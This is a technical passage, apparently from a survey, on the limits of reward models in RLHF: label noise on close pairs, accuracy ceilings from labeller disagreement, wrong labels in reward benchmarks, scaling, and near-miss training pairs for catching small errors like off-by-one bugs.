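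Where the model stores the information also matters. A scalar reward model normally computes its score from the vector at the last token of the answer. On language models' own attempts at BigCodeBench problems, with a prompt that did not mention correctness, a direction in that vector space picked the correct program 48–54% of the time, depending on the model. Averaging the vectors over the whole program raised this to 71–77%. On HumanEval, the last token did better, at 65–75% against 50–64% for the average. An output layer at the last token can therefore miss information that the network has computed at other tokens, although training the whole network may bring that information to the last token.

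### Why an off-by-one error can require tracing

Some errors are visible in a short stretch of text, and a network may recognise them from similar code. A model that has read enough Python could learn that a sum "from 1 to n" usually goes with `range(1, n+1)`. In other programs, whether a boundary is right depends on what happens elsewhere. This loop correctly adds the integers from 1 to n:

```
total, i = 0, 0
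while i < n:
    i += 1
    total += i
```

For n = 5, the code adds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and returns 15. With the last two lines swapped, it adds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns 10. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes the swapped version but breaks the original.

| Order inside the loop | Total with `i < n` | Total with `i <= n` |
|---|---|---|
| Increase `i`, then add it | 15 | 21 |
| Add `i`, then increase it | 10 | 15 |

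Neither the comparison sign nor the order of the lines determines on its own whether the program is correct. Suppose a reward model scores the sign and the order separately and adds the two scores. It must score `<` above `<=` to rank the first row correctly, and `<=` above `<` to rank the second. It can get only one of the two pairs right, so its accuracy on them is at most 50%.

Training on both pairs wouldn't help such a model. If its vectors represent the sign and the order separately, the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors in the first row is exactly the opposite of the difference in the second. At a margin of 0, the two gradients on the output layer cancel. NormBT would increase the weight of both pairs, but the larger gradients would still cancel.

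To rank both pairs correctly, the network has to represent how the sign and the order work together, for example by following the value of `i` through the loop. A scalar reward model has a single pass through a fixed number of layers in which to do this or recognise the combination from similar code. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out, and a longer loop with more variables needs more steps. A judge that reasons in writing before deciding can record the value of `i` after each step.

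## What preference labels reveal about small errors

A reward model that can trace a loop will use that ability when scoring only if doing so lowers the training loss. On ordinary preference data this is rarely necessary, because easier cues are enough to predict most labels. When the better response depends on a small error, the label is less likely to be right. Even a model that fitted such data perfectly could learn little about off-by-one errors.

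### Training on the first half of each answer

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of each answer a reward model needs. They cut both answers in every training pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens, then used the shortened pairs to train a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Gemma 2B. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original RewardBench. Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow are widely used preference collections. In the fourth, SHP, people wrote the answers as well as judging them.

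| Training data | Whole answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Models trained on half of each answer scored within a point of the whole-answer model on three collections and six points higher on RLHFlow. Accuracy changed more in some categories than overall. With Skywork data, training on the first half lowered chat accuracy from 80.7% to 73.2% and raised reasoning accuracy from 70.4% to 77.7%. With RLHFlow data, reasoning accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Qi and colleagues suggest that cutting the answers removes noise, but the 24-point rise may also reflect variation between training runs, and the tables have no error bars.

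An early cue can be substantive. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and the wrong answer opens by saying 9.11 is. That first sentence is enough to identify the worse answer, but only for a reader who knows which number is bigger. Other early cues, such as length, have nothing to do with correctness. Cutting two answers by the same percentage leaves the longer one longer, so a preference for length would still affect the choice.

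Suppose two ten-line functions are identical except for a mistake in the last line. A model trained only on the first halves of answers learns nothing from this pair, because the two halves are identical and get the same score, so the gradient is zero. Yet such models did about as well on the benchmark as models trained on whole answers. Either the training data contain few pairs of this kind, or models learn little from them even when trained on whole answers, or the benchmark rarely tests what models learn from them.

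The later text in an answer still helps predict the labels. When Qi and colleagues used a DPO model to score longer and longer openings of the Skywork answers, its rankings agreed increasingly well with the labels. But a reward model can reach a respectable average accuracy without learning to check an answer's last line.

### Label noise and the quality gap

Labels are also less reliable when a difference is hard to see. Sun and colleagues assume that labellers find two answers harder to tell apart when their quality is similar, and write the chance of a correct label as

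P(correct label) = σ(β × quality gap).

Here β measures the labeller's ability, not the smoothness from the previous section. A labeller with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β is almost always right. With β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so labels are nearly random when the gap is small.

Wrong labels are therefore concentrated on close pairs. Suppose the difference in quality between two random answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Labellers with β = 1 would get about 78% of all labels right. They would mislabel 38% of the pairs with a gap below 1 and 12% of the others. The close pairs would make up less than two fifths of all pairs but receive about two thirds of the wrong labels.

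Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions, comparing answers to different prompts raises the share of correct labels, because the answers differ more in quality on average. But these comparisons would rarely pair the correct sum with the off-by-one sum, since both answer the same prompt.

A single β cannot describe the off-by-one pair, because labels depend on the quality gap the labeller perceives, and this pair's gap is wide but easy to miss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows for this by letting the chance of a reversed label depend on the content and on how the two answers relate. Some wrong labels, such as those from careless clicks, are unrelated to how close the answers are, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also simulates wrong labels on easy comparisons.

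*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that many labellers don't examine details closely. In its experiment, fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they noticed only 9% of the time. One participant had chosen an account of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", but then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", even though it wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so noticing the swap depended on memory as well as careful reading.

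### How many labels a close pair needs

Suppose many people label the same pair independently and a share p of them prefers the better answer. If they were only guessing, the share after n labels would be near 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. At 95% confidence, the lead over 50% has to be about 1.96 times that, which gives

n = (0.98 / (p − 0.5))².

| Quality gap, with β = 1 | Share who prefer the better answer | Labels needed |
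|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | About 1,540 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | About 64 |
| 1 | 0.73 | About 18 |
| 2 | 0.88 | About 7 |

Halving a small gap quadruples the number of labels needed. The formula is rough for small numbers, but an exact test also needs fewer than ten labels at 0.88, because a vote of eight to one is enough. With 1,540 labels, the better answer has only about an even chance of showing a clear lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,140 labels.

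Ordinary preference data usually have one label per pair, but a reward model can combine evidence from different pairs whose correct label depends on the same kind of mistake. How reliable that evidence is depends partly on how many such pairs the data contain. If one pair in 1,000 depended on an off-by-one error, a dataset of 80,000 pairs would contain 80 of them. If each label were right 52.5% of the time, there would be about a 29% chance that most of the 80 labels favoured the wrong answer. Even a perfectly optimised reward model would then learn to prefer answers with the error.

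More data would correct the model's ranking of the two answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same scaling trend with clean labels as with 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. The paper's theory predicts that trend under noise only with more comparisons. But even with unlimited data, the model would learn the labellers' uncertainty. If 52.5% of them prefer the correct sum, the best-fitting reward margin is 0.1, and a small preference for longer answers could outweigh it.

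Results from human-labelled data fit this account. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares 36 reward models, built from three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained with six losses on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On RM-Bench, a model that cannot detect the error averages 50%, whatever style it prefers. The 36 models averaged between 50% and 59% in maths, and between 48% and 57% in code except for one model at 34%. The best of the 36 reached 74% on chat and 91% on safety.

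Weak coding knowledge in the base models might explain the code scores. A lack of graded labels does not explain them, since the HelpSteer labels have seven levels of preference, and neither does a single pass through the data, since training ran for eight epochs.

### Why reward models tolerate flipped labels

Reward models can lose little accuracy even when many of their training labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs, using four preference datasets and base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy held steady until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

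The arithmetic of random flips explains much of this. If a share q of labels is flipped, the share that favours the better answer becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2q) × (p − 0.5).

At q = 0.3, a preference's lead over 50% shrinks to two fifths of its size but keeps its sign. A preference of 0.88 becomes 0.65, which still takes only about 40 labels to detect. A preference of 0.525 becomes 0.51, which takes about 9,600. A large dataset can supply 40 labels for a common, obvious difference, but probably not 9,600 for a rare, subtle one.

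Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so it doesn't show when a model becomes less confident. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 while most rankings stayed the same. Wu saw a similar pattern in DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters. Its average margin had halved by the time 16% of the labels were flipped, but its accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% flipped.

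Accuracy also fell more than "held steady" suggests. With 30% of labels flipped, Shen and colleagues' models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, it keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its lead over guessing, which would score 50%.

The study offers little evidence either way about close pairs. On RewardBench, chat and safety accuracy held up until 40% of the labels were flipped. On the Chat-Hard and reasoning pairs, Shen and colleagues write that most of their models were too weak to show differences properly. A model already near chance on such pairs has little accuracy to lose, so its average will look robust to flipped labels.

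The researchers also compared two training sets of equal size, one containing only pairs with dissimilar answers and the other a random sample of pairs. For models with at least a billion parameters, the choice made little difference to average accuracy on held-out pairs. This is consistent with these models learning most of what that average measures from pairs with dissimilar answers.

Wu reports a contrary result. He flipped 30% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, choosing either the pairs with the highest reward margins or those with the lowest. Flipping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. The result held for both DeBERTa and the larger Gemma-2-2B. With DeBERTa, the low-margin flips reversed 40% of the model's preferences and the high-margin flips 23%. If the models had learned mainly from clear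 pairs, the high-margin flips should have done more damage.

This result comes from one collection and two small models. A low margin also shows only that a reward model could barely separate two answers, which may still have differed clearly in quality. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that reward models learn only from clear pairs. It also makes their tolerance to randomly flipped labels less reassuring. Real mistakes fall more often on hard pairs, and in Wu's test mistakes concentrated there did far more harm than the same number spread evenly.

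### Clear preferences in learning theory

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, relate how well a reward model can learn to how often preferences are nearly even. Their measure of failure is regret: the average true quality lost by picking the answer that the learned reward scores highest instead of the best one. Their margin condition limits the share of prompts on which the best answer beats another with a probability of no more than 0.5 + t. That share must be at most

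c × t^(α / (1 − α)),

where c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear preferences are. The researchers then prove that regret is at most a constant times

(squared error of the learned reward)^(1 / (3 − 2α)).

In the table, c is 1 and t is 0.1. The last column applies their bound for neural networks to an input of ten numbers and a reward function with smoothness 2, ignoring logarithmic factors.

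| α | Most prompts allowed within 0.1 of an even preference | Exponent on the squared error | Increase in data that halves the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1/3 | About 2 million times |
| 1/2 | 10% | 1/2 | About 16,000 times |
| 2/3 | 1% | 3/5 | About 3,300 times |
| Approaching 1 | Almost none | Approaching 1 | Approaching 128 times |

These are upper bounds, so actual learning may be much faster. The comparison between rows is more informative than the individual numbers. When few preferences are close to even, the guarantee improves much faster with more data.

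Luo and colleagues tested the effect of unclear labels in a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of the comparisons. Regret on clean test data rose with the share replaced, and results varied more from run to run. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs.

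Filtering out a pair of equally good essays does little harm, and neither does misranking them, because regret counts only lost quality. But the theory assumes that a wide quality gap produces clear preferences, and this fails for off-by-one pairs when labellers skim. A filter that removed every pair with split votes would then discard the off-by-one pairs along with the essays, losing the evidence about the bugs.

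### Labels from tests and proof checkers

Label noise cannot explain every failure on small errors. In Sun and colleagues' formula, labels approach perfection as β grows without bound, and a unit test that covers the deciding case comes close to that limit. Running both sums determines their order with one label instead of 1,540. A proof checker does the same for a Lean proof. Tests can miss a boundary case, but people can fix the test suite by adding it.

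A reward model can learn surface cues even when every label is correct. If correct programs in a collection tend to have more comments, the model can lower its loss by counting comments. Pairs that differ only by a single planted error also remove that shortcut. If a reward model trained on many such pairs, with machine-checked labels, still ranked new pairs at chance, neither noisy labels nor surface cues could be the cause. The more likely causes would be that the two programs' representations are so close that the gradients are small, or that the network cannot work out what the changed line does in one pass.

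## The highest pairwise accuracy that can be reached

Errors and disagreement in a test set's labels limit the pairwise accuracy a reward model can reach. The accuracy ceiling is the highest pairwise accuracy any predictor could reach against a given set of labels.

### The ceiling formula

For one pair, let p be the probability that a label favours the first answer. A predictor that picks the first answer is right with probability p, and one that picks the second is right with probability 1 − p. The better choice is right with the larger of these probabilities, so over a whole test set

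ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p).

Choosing randomly between the two answers is no more accurate than always choosing the one most labellers prefer. If the label favours the first answer with probability p, a predictor that picks that answer with probability s is right with probability s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p), which lies between p and 1 − p. More computation doesn't help either once the predictor correctly identifies the answer most labellers prefer, because the text doesn't show whose vote became the label.

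When the label is one reader's vote, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on the two essays that split readers 60 to 40 is 60%. It can reach 100% on the off-by-one pair if the label comes from running a test.

The ceiling also depends on how many votes go into each label. When five independent readers vote on the essays and the majority becomes the label, the ceiling rises from 60% to 68%. With 101 readers it is about 98%. If readers are evenly divided on a pair, the ceiling stays at 50% no matter how many vote.

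### What a score near 78% can mean

Suppose 60% of the pairs in a test set are easy and 40% are close, and a reward model scores 95% on the easy pairs and 52% on the close ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 52% = 77.8%.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Close pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 95 | 52 | 77.8 |
| Perfect on easy pairs | 100 | 52 | 80.8 |
| Better on close pairs | 95 | 75 | 87.0 |

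Getting every easy pair right would add only three points to pairwise accuracy. The larger gain has to come from the close pairs, and whether it is possible depends on the labels.

The close pairs may be matters of taste. If single votes split 97 to 3 on the easy pairs and 60 to 40 on the close ones, the ceiling is 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 60% = 82.2%. The model is 4.4 points below that, so it has little room to improve.

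If the close pairs instead contain off-by-one errors and tests supply their labels, the ceiling is 98.2%, or 100% if the easy labels are certain too. The model is at least 20 points short, and 19 of those points come from close pairs that it could have ranked correctly. The headline score is 77.8% in both cases.

Real benchmarks show the same ambiguity. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on about 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, each labelled by one user's vote. It also tested them on pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt by the same language model at the same problem, using unit tests, answer keys and similar checks to determine correctness. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of the votes and had the highest average accuracy on the checked pairs, at 69%. An ensemble of language models had the highest agreement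 with the votes, at 68.6%.

The ceiling on the votes is unknown, because one vote per pair can't show how people would split on that pair. It could be slightly or far above 69%. On the checked pairs, the ceiling is close to 100%, kept below it only by cases such as a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question. Nearly all of the 31 points Athene lost on those pairs therefore come from its own errors. It scored 79% on maths, 68% on code and 59% on graduate-level science questions.

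### Agreement between people

Researchers often estimate the ceiling from how often people agree with each other. Shen and colleagues quote agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions, both from early RLHF work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.7%, so the researchers attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

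That conclusion doesn't follow, because agreement between two people is usually lower than the ceiling. If a share p of labellers prefers the first answer, two labellers drawn at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

When a fraction p = 0.8 of labellers prefer the same response, two random labellers agree 68% of the time. A model that always sides with the majority agrees with a random labeller 80% of the time. So a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it doesn't have to share any one person's unusual tastes or careless mistakes.

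The agreement rate is in fact the lowest value that the ceiling can take, if each label is one person's vote and people vote independently. The ceiling equals the agreement rate when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. It is highest when all pairs divide people to the same degree. For an agreement rate a, that highest value is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Possible ceiling for single votes |
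|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76% | 76–86% |
| General instructions | 73% | 73–84% |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 71–83% |

The model for research reports could be 6 or 17 points below its ceiling. If its test labels combine the three experts' votes, the gap could be even larger.

The same problem affects ceilings that come from splitting a group of raters in half. *UrbanAlign* (2026) does this for pairs of street images and measures how often the two halves reach the same majority verdict. The halves agreed 81.6% of the time on which street looks safer. Because each half's majority contains chance variation, a perfect predictor could agree with one half more often than that, up to 90% of the time. *UrbanAlign* nevertheless suggests that the category is fully solved, because its model scored 81.8%. On the other five questions, such as which street looks livelier, the model scored 9 to 18 points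 below even the agreement between halves.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a model judge that did better than this kind of human benchmark. Four people labelled 168 images, and pairs of them agreed on 57.6% of the images on average. The judge matched the majority of the four on 67.9%, partly because a majority is easier to match than a single person. The judge's scores also correlated at 0.70 with the four people's average, while each person's scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three.

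### Designers' votes in TASTE

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) calculates two ceilings from a data set with five votes on every pair. Professional designers compared posters, logos and other images from four image generators on nine criteria, including typography and colour. The votes were unanimous on 17.3% of the pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

Their single-rater ceiling is 74.1%. They describe it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but their formula calculates the share of all five votes on the winning side. That share includes the designer's own vote, which matters most in a 3–2 split. For each designer in the majority, the other four are tied 2–2, and for each designer in the minority, the other four voted 3–1 against them. If a tie counts as half correct, the average accuracy across the five designers is 30%, but the published formula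 gives 60%.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Published formula | Own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4–1 | 36.1 | 80 | 80 |
| 3–2 | 46.6 | 60 | 30 |
| All pairs | 100 | 74.1 | 60.2 |

So a designer predicts the majority of the other four about 60% of the time. The published formula would give a high figure even if the designers had voted at random. Five coin tosses put 68.75% of the votes on the winning side on average, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than 50% of the time. (Zhu and colleagues give 62.5% as the average for random raters, but that is the chance of a 3–2 split.)

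Their second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that the best possible predictor is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and guesses on 3–2 pairs. They add that any accuracy above 78% probably means that test labels have leaked into training or that the labels are faulty.

This second figure is a convention rather than a strict limit. If in every pair 70% of all designers preferred the better image, panels of five would vote 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 39% and 3–2 on 44%, which is close to the observed split. A predictor that always picked the image most designers preferred would then agree with the panel's majority on 84% of pairs. The ceiling would be lower if the pairs varied more in how evenly they divided designers. A score of 80% would be a reason to check for leaked labels, but it wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong.

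Accuracy at each level of agreement is more informative than either ceiling. Zhu and colleagues trained small models on the designers' votes and reported the models' accuracy for each kind of vote.

| Model | All pairs | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each image separately | 58.3 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 55.8 |
| Compares the two images directly | 61.1 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

When five designers agree, the label is rarely due to chance, so the ceiling on those pairs is close to 100%. Both models still got about a third of them wrong. Fixing those errors would raise the second model's overall accuracy by about six points, regardless of the ceiling on the other pairs.

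A scalar reward model can have a slightly lower ceiling than the formula gives, because majority verdicts can form a cycle. This happened for about 12% of the prompts, where image A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. No set of scores can rank all three pairs in a cycle correctly. Each prompt has four images and therefore six pairs, so getting one pair wrong in every such prompt lowers overall accuracy by about two points. Larger panels would probably remove some of these cycles.

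### Estimating a ceiling from a few votes

The coin-toss problem is worse when each item has fewer votes. If p is exactly 0.5, the winning side's share of the votes averages 100% with one vote, 75% with three and 58% with 25. Treating that share as the ceiling makes random labels look predictable.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies this problem with texts that people labelled for emotion. The main data set, GoEmotions, has an average of 3.4 labellers per text. The method also applies to preference votes, although Inoshita didn't test it on them.

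Inoshita splits each text's labellers into two groups, then estimates the ceiling from the first group's votes and tests a classifier against the second group's, so that no vote is used twice. A chance majority in one group is unlikely to recur in the other, so the estimate can't fit the noise in the test labels. As a check, Inoshita builds an ideal predictor from the first group's votes and scores it against the second group's.

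Splitting the labellers leaves even fewer votes for the estimate, so Inoshita compares several statistical corrections for small samples. Inoshita also estimates how often each labeller answers at random and removes that noise. Inoshita accepts a claim about the ceiling only if it holds under the least favourable combination of these choices.

The choice of estimator changed the conclusion. With seven emotion categories, uncorrected vote shares gave a ceiling of 74.2%, and one of the corrected estimates gave 60.9%. The classifier's accuracy was 61.2%, so it was either 13 points below the ceiling or slightly above it. Inoshita treats a result above the ceiling as a warning that the estimate is wrong. Across all the methods, unavoidable error made up between 38% and 103% of the classifier's total error. Further checks supported only the claim that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable,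 so as much as two thirds might still be due to the classifier.

Removing labeller noise can also lower the estimated minimum error. For irony, which is a yes-or-no label and so closer to a preference vote, the raw labels implied that even the best predictor would be wrong 21–26% of the time. The most conservative estimate after removing noise was 14%. A classifier tested on the noisy labels still can't get its error below the higher estimate, but more careful labelling would raise the accuracy it could reach.

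### Wrong labels in reward benchmarks

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench, JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. They collected answers from 114 models and estimated each model's ability from its results. For a correctly labelled item, stronger models should agree with the label more often than weaker ones. If agreement falls as ability rises, the label may be wrong.

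To test this, the researchers fitted two curves to each item's results. Under one, a sufficiently strong model would always agree with the label, and under the other it never would. They flagged the 874 items, about 5% of those tested, for which the second curve fitted better. GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each label, judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

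The last column below shows the ceiling on pairwise accuracy if four fifths of the flagged labels are reversed and all other labels are correct.

| Benchmark subset | Labels flagged | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, Hard | 32% | 74% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 21% | 83% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 14% | 89% |
| RM-Bench chat, Normal | 13% | 90% |
| RM-Bench code, Normal | 12% | 90% |
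| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 10% | 92% |
| RM-Bench maths, Normal | 1% | 99% |

The highest accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs with matched styles was 60.5%, far below a ceiling of 90%, so wrong labels don't explain the near-chance results there. Wrong labels matter more on the Hard chat comparisons, where the chosen answer is shorter or plainer than the rejected one. Land and Bikel point out that the detail missing from the chosen answer can outweigh the error planted in the rejected one, which makes the official label doubtful.

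Some pairs have no correct label. In one RM-Bench item, two Go functions use essentially the same loop to keep the strings that start with a given prefix, yet one is labeled chosen and the other rejected. Land and Bikel removed 137 items before their main analysis because the models' most common answer was invalid or tied, and 66 of these came from RM-Bench's code domain.

A reward model can also gain points by agreeing with wrong labels. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest RewardBench 2 average among the models compared earlier, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on preference benchmarks. Other reward models agreed with 38%. About 10% of RewardBench 2's labels are suspect, so this difference could add around four points to the model's score there. It led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points.

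Land and Bikel suggest that benchmark items may have leaked into the model's training data, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. They couldn't check, because the developers haven't released the training data for this version. A reward model could also have learned the same labelling habits from other data.

In close comparisons, their audit could mistake a correct label for a wrong one. It flagged 6 of 165 expert-written science questions that the researchers treat as correctly labelled. On the flagged questions, weak models seem to answer at random, while strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer. An off-by-one error that most strong models miss would produce the same pattern.

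### Whether scale can raise the ceiling

For a fixed set of labels and a fixed input, no amount of scale can raise the ceiling, because the formula contains nothing about the model. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a similar result for generated text. A model's output depends on the target answer only through the input, so the output can't carry more information about the target than the input does. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

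R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target Y and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the input X removes. R* is 1 for a proof or a fully specified program, if any version that passes the check counts as correct. It is below 1 when the right answer depends on taste.

R* measures information rather than accuracy, so it can be very different from the accuracy ceiling. If each answer is equally likely to win before anyone reads the pair, a 60–40 split has an accuracy ceiling of 60% but an R* of 0.03.

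In Majumdar's scaling law, the loss is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more data and parameters. The second, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. Scale doesn't reduce it, but a more informative input can. If the input also identified the reader judging the two essays, and that reader had stable tastes, the ceiling on that pair could rise from 60% towards 100%.

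Measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. *WorldPM* (2025) found that larger reward models and more data improved accuracy on objective and adversarial tests, but not on subjective ones. It suggests that style preferences may be limiting the subjective scores. Accuracy would also stay flat if the labels set a ceiling, or if the tests require a skill that scaling doesn't improve.

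TASTE shows that accuracy can stop rising with model size well below the highest level a model can reach. Zhu and colleagues tested the same family of vision-language models at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models agreed with the designers' majority on 53.0%, 53.9% and 53.6% of the pairs, and none of the nine ready-made systems in the study reached 55%. But a small model trained on the designers' votes reached 61.1% on held-out pairs.

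Earlier studies found slow gains rather than a clear limit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted this formula to reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as many parameters add 1.6 points and ten times as many comparisons add 3.5. Going from 72% to 80% through data alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons, or roughly 17 million.

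The formula has no irreducible term, so it would eventually predict an accuracy above 100%. It describes the range the researchers measured and can't show where the curve would flatten. On a different mix of data, they found a sharp change between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, which made even this simple fit unreliable.

The gain from more training data also depends on the data set and the test. Shen and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 points on held-out pairs from a collection about safety, more than for the other three collections. On the first RewardBench, more data from the same collection often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. The composition of the training set can therefore cause a plateau unrelated to the test labels.

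### Measurements that separate taste from missed errors

A developer can find out whether the close pairs on which the model scores 52% are matters of taste or contain errors that the model misses. The most direct way is to have several people vote on each pair, have some of them vote again later, and run a test wherever one exists.

| Measurement on close pairs | Matter of taste | Missed error |
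|---|---|---|
| Votes from different people | Split, even after careful reading | Unanimous after careful checking |
| Second vote by the same person | Usually the same | Often changes if the person skims |
| Test run or proof check | Can't settle the order | Settles the order |

Repeat votes help because a split between people doesn't show whether they have different tastes or are unsure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the relationship as

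disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's two votes = τ / 2,

where τ measures how much people differ in their lasting preferences. It is zero if everyone has the same chance of choosing the first answer.

Suppose votes on a pair split 60 to 40, so two different people disagree 48% of the time. If everyone has a fixed taste, one person's two votes never disagree, and the difference between the two disagreement rates is 48 points. If everyone skims and has a 60% chance of choosing the correct sum each time, one person's two votes also disagree 48% of the time, and the difference is zero. The accuracy ceiling for single votes is 60% in both cases, but more careful labelling would raise it only in the second.

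Repeat votes can still mislead, because people may remember their earlier choice and repeat it, which makes a guess look like a lasting preference. Someone who wrongly believes that `range(1, n)` includes n will make the same mistake each time, which also looks like a preference. Running the code would expose that mistake, so repeat votes are most useful for pairs where tests can't show which response is better.

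A developer should also report accuracy separately for pairs on which people agree and pairs on which they disagree, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Ideally, the developer would use one group of votes to sort the pairs and another to label them, for the same reason that Inoshita splits the labellers. With ten votes per pair, the developer could use five for sorting and five for labelling.

A rougher but much cheaper check is to collect two independent votes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, which estimates the agreement rate with a standard error of at most 1.6 points. If the rate is 90%, the ceiling for single votes is probably at least 87%, so a model whose accuracy has stalled at 78% has room to improve. If the rate is 70%, the ceiling could be from about 70% to 82%, and the developer needs more votes per pair to narrow the range.

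## Ways to make reward models notice small errors

If a reward model misses errors that a test would catch, developers can change its training pairs, their labels or how the model evaluates responses. They can also run the code. Reweighting the existing pairs isn't enough, since accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs was still at chance with NormBT, which uses this method.

### Near-miss training pairs

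In a near-miss pair, length and tone can't identify the better answer. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. These models tend to give high scores to plausible wrong steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in a benchmark called PRMBench and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones. The training data contribute to this bias. In PRM800K, a collection of human-labelled steps, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step can make a whole solution wrong.

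PRISM trains reward models on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the two scores. The existing labels supply about 26,000 pairs. PRISM creates more by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, which brings the total to about 220,000 without new labelling. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, the correct next step might be 3x = 15. The later step x = 5 is true, but PRISM treats it as wrong because it comes too early.

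| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Pairwise loss, no later steps | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| Later steps added, each step scored separately | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| PRISM | 47.1 | 12.7 |

The later steps helped much more with the pairwise loss than with separate labels. PRISM also rejected three times as many correct steps as the original model, but a stricter threshold doesn't fully explain the change. The average of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps rose from 63% to 70%, and it had a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across thresholds.

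Agrawal and colleagues accept the extra rejections because wrongly accepted answers put a limit on best-of-N sampling. Suppose a share p of a policy's answers is correct, and a checker accepts all of those plus a share α of the wrong ones. As N grows, the chance of selecting a correct answer approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × α).

With p = 0.2, the limit is 26% if the checker accepts 70% of wrong answers and 33% if it accepts half. If the checker rejects some correct answers, the policy only has to write more of them.

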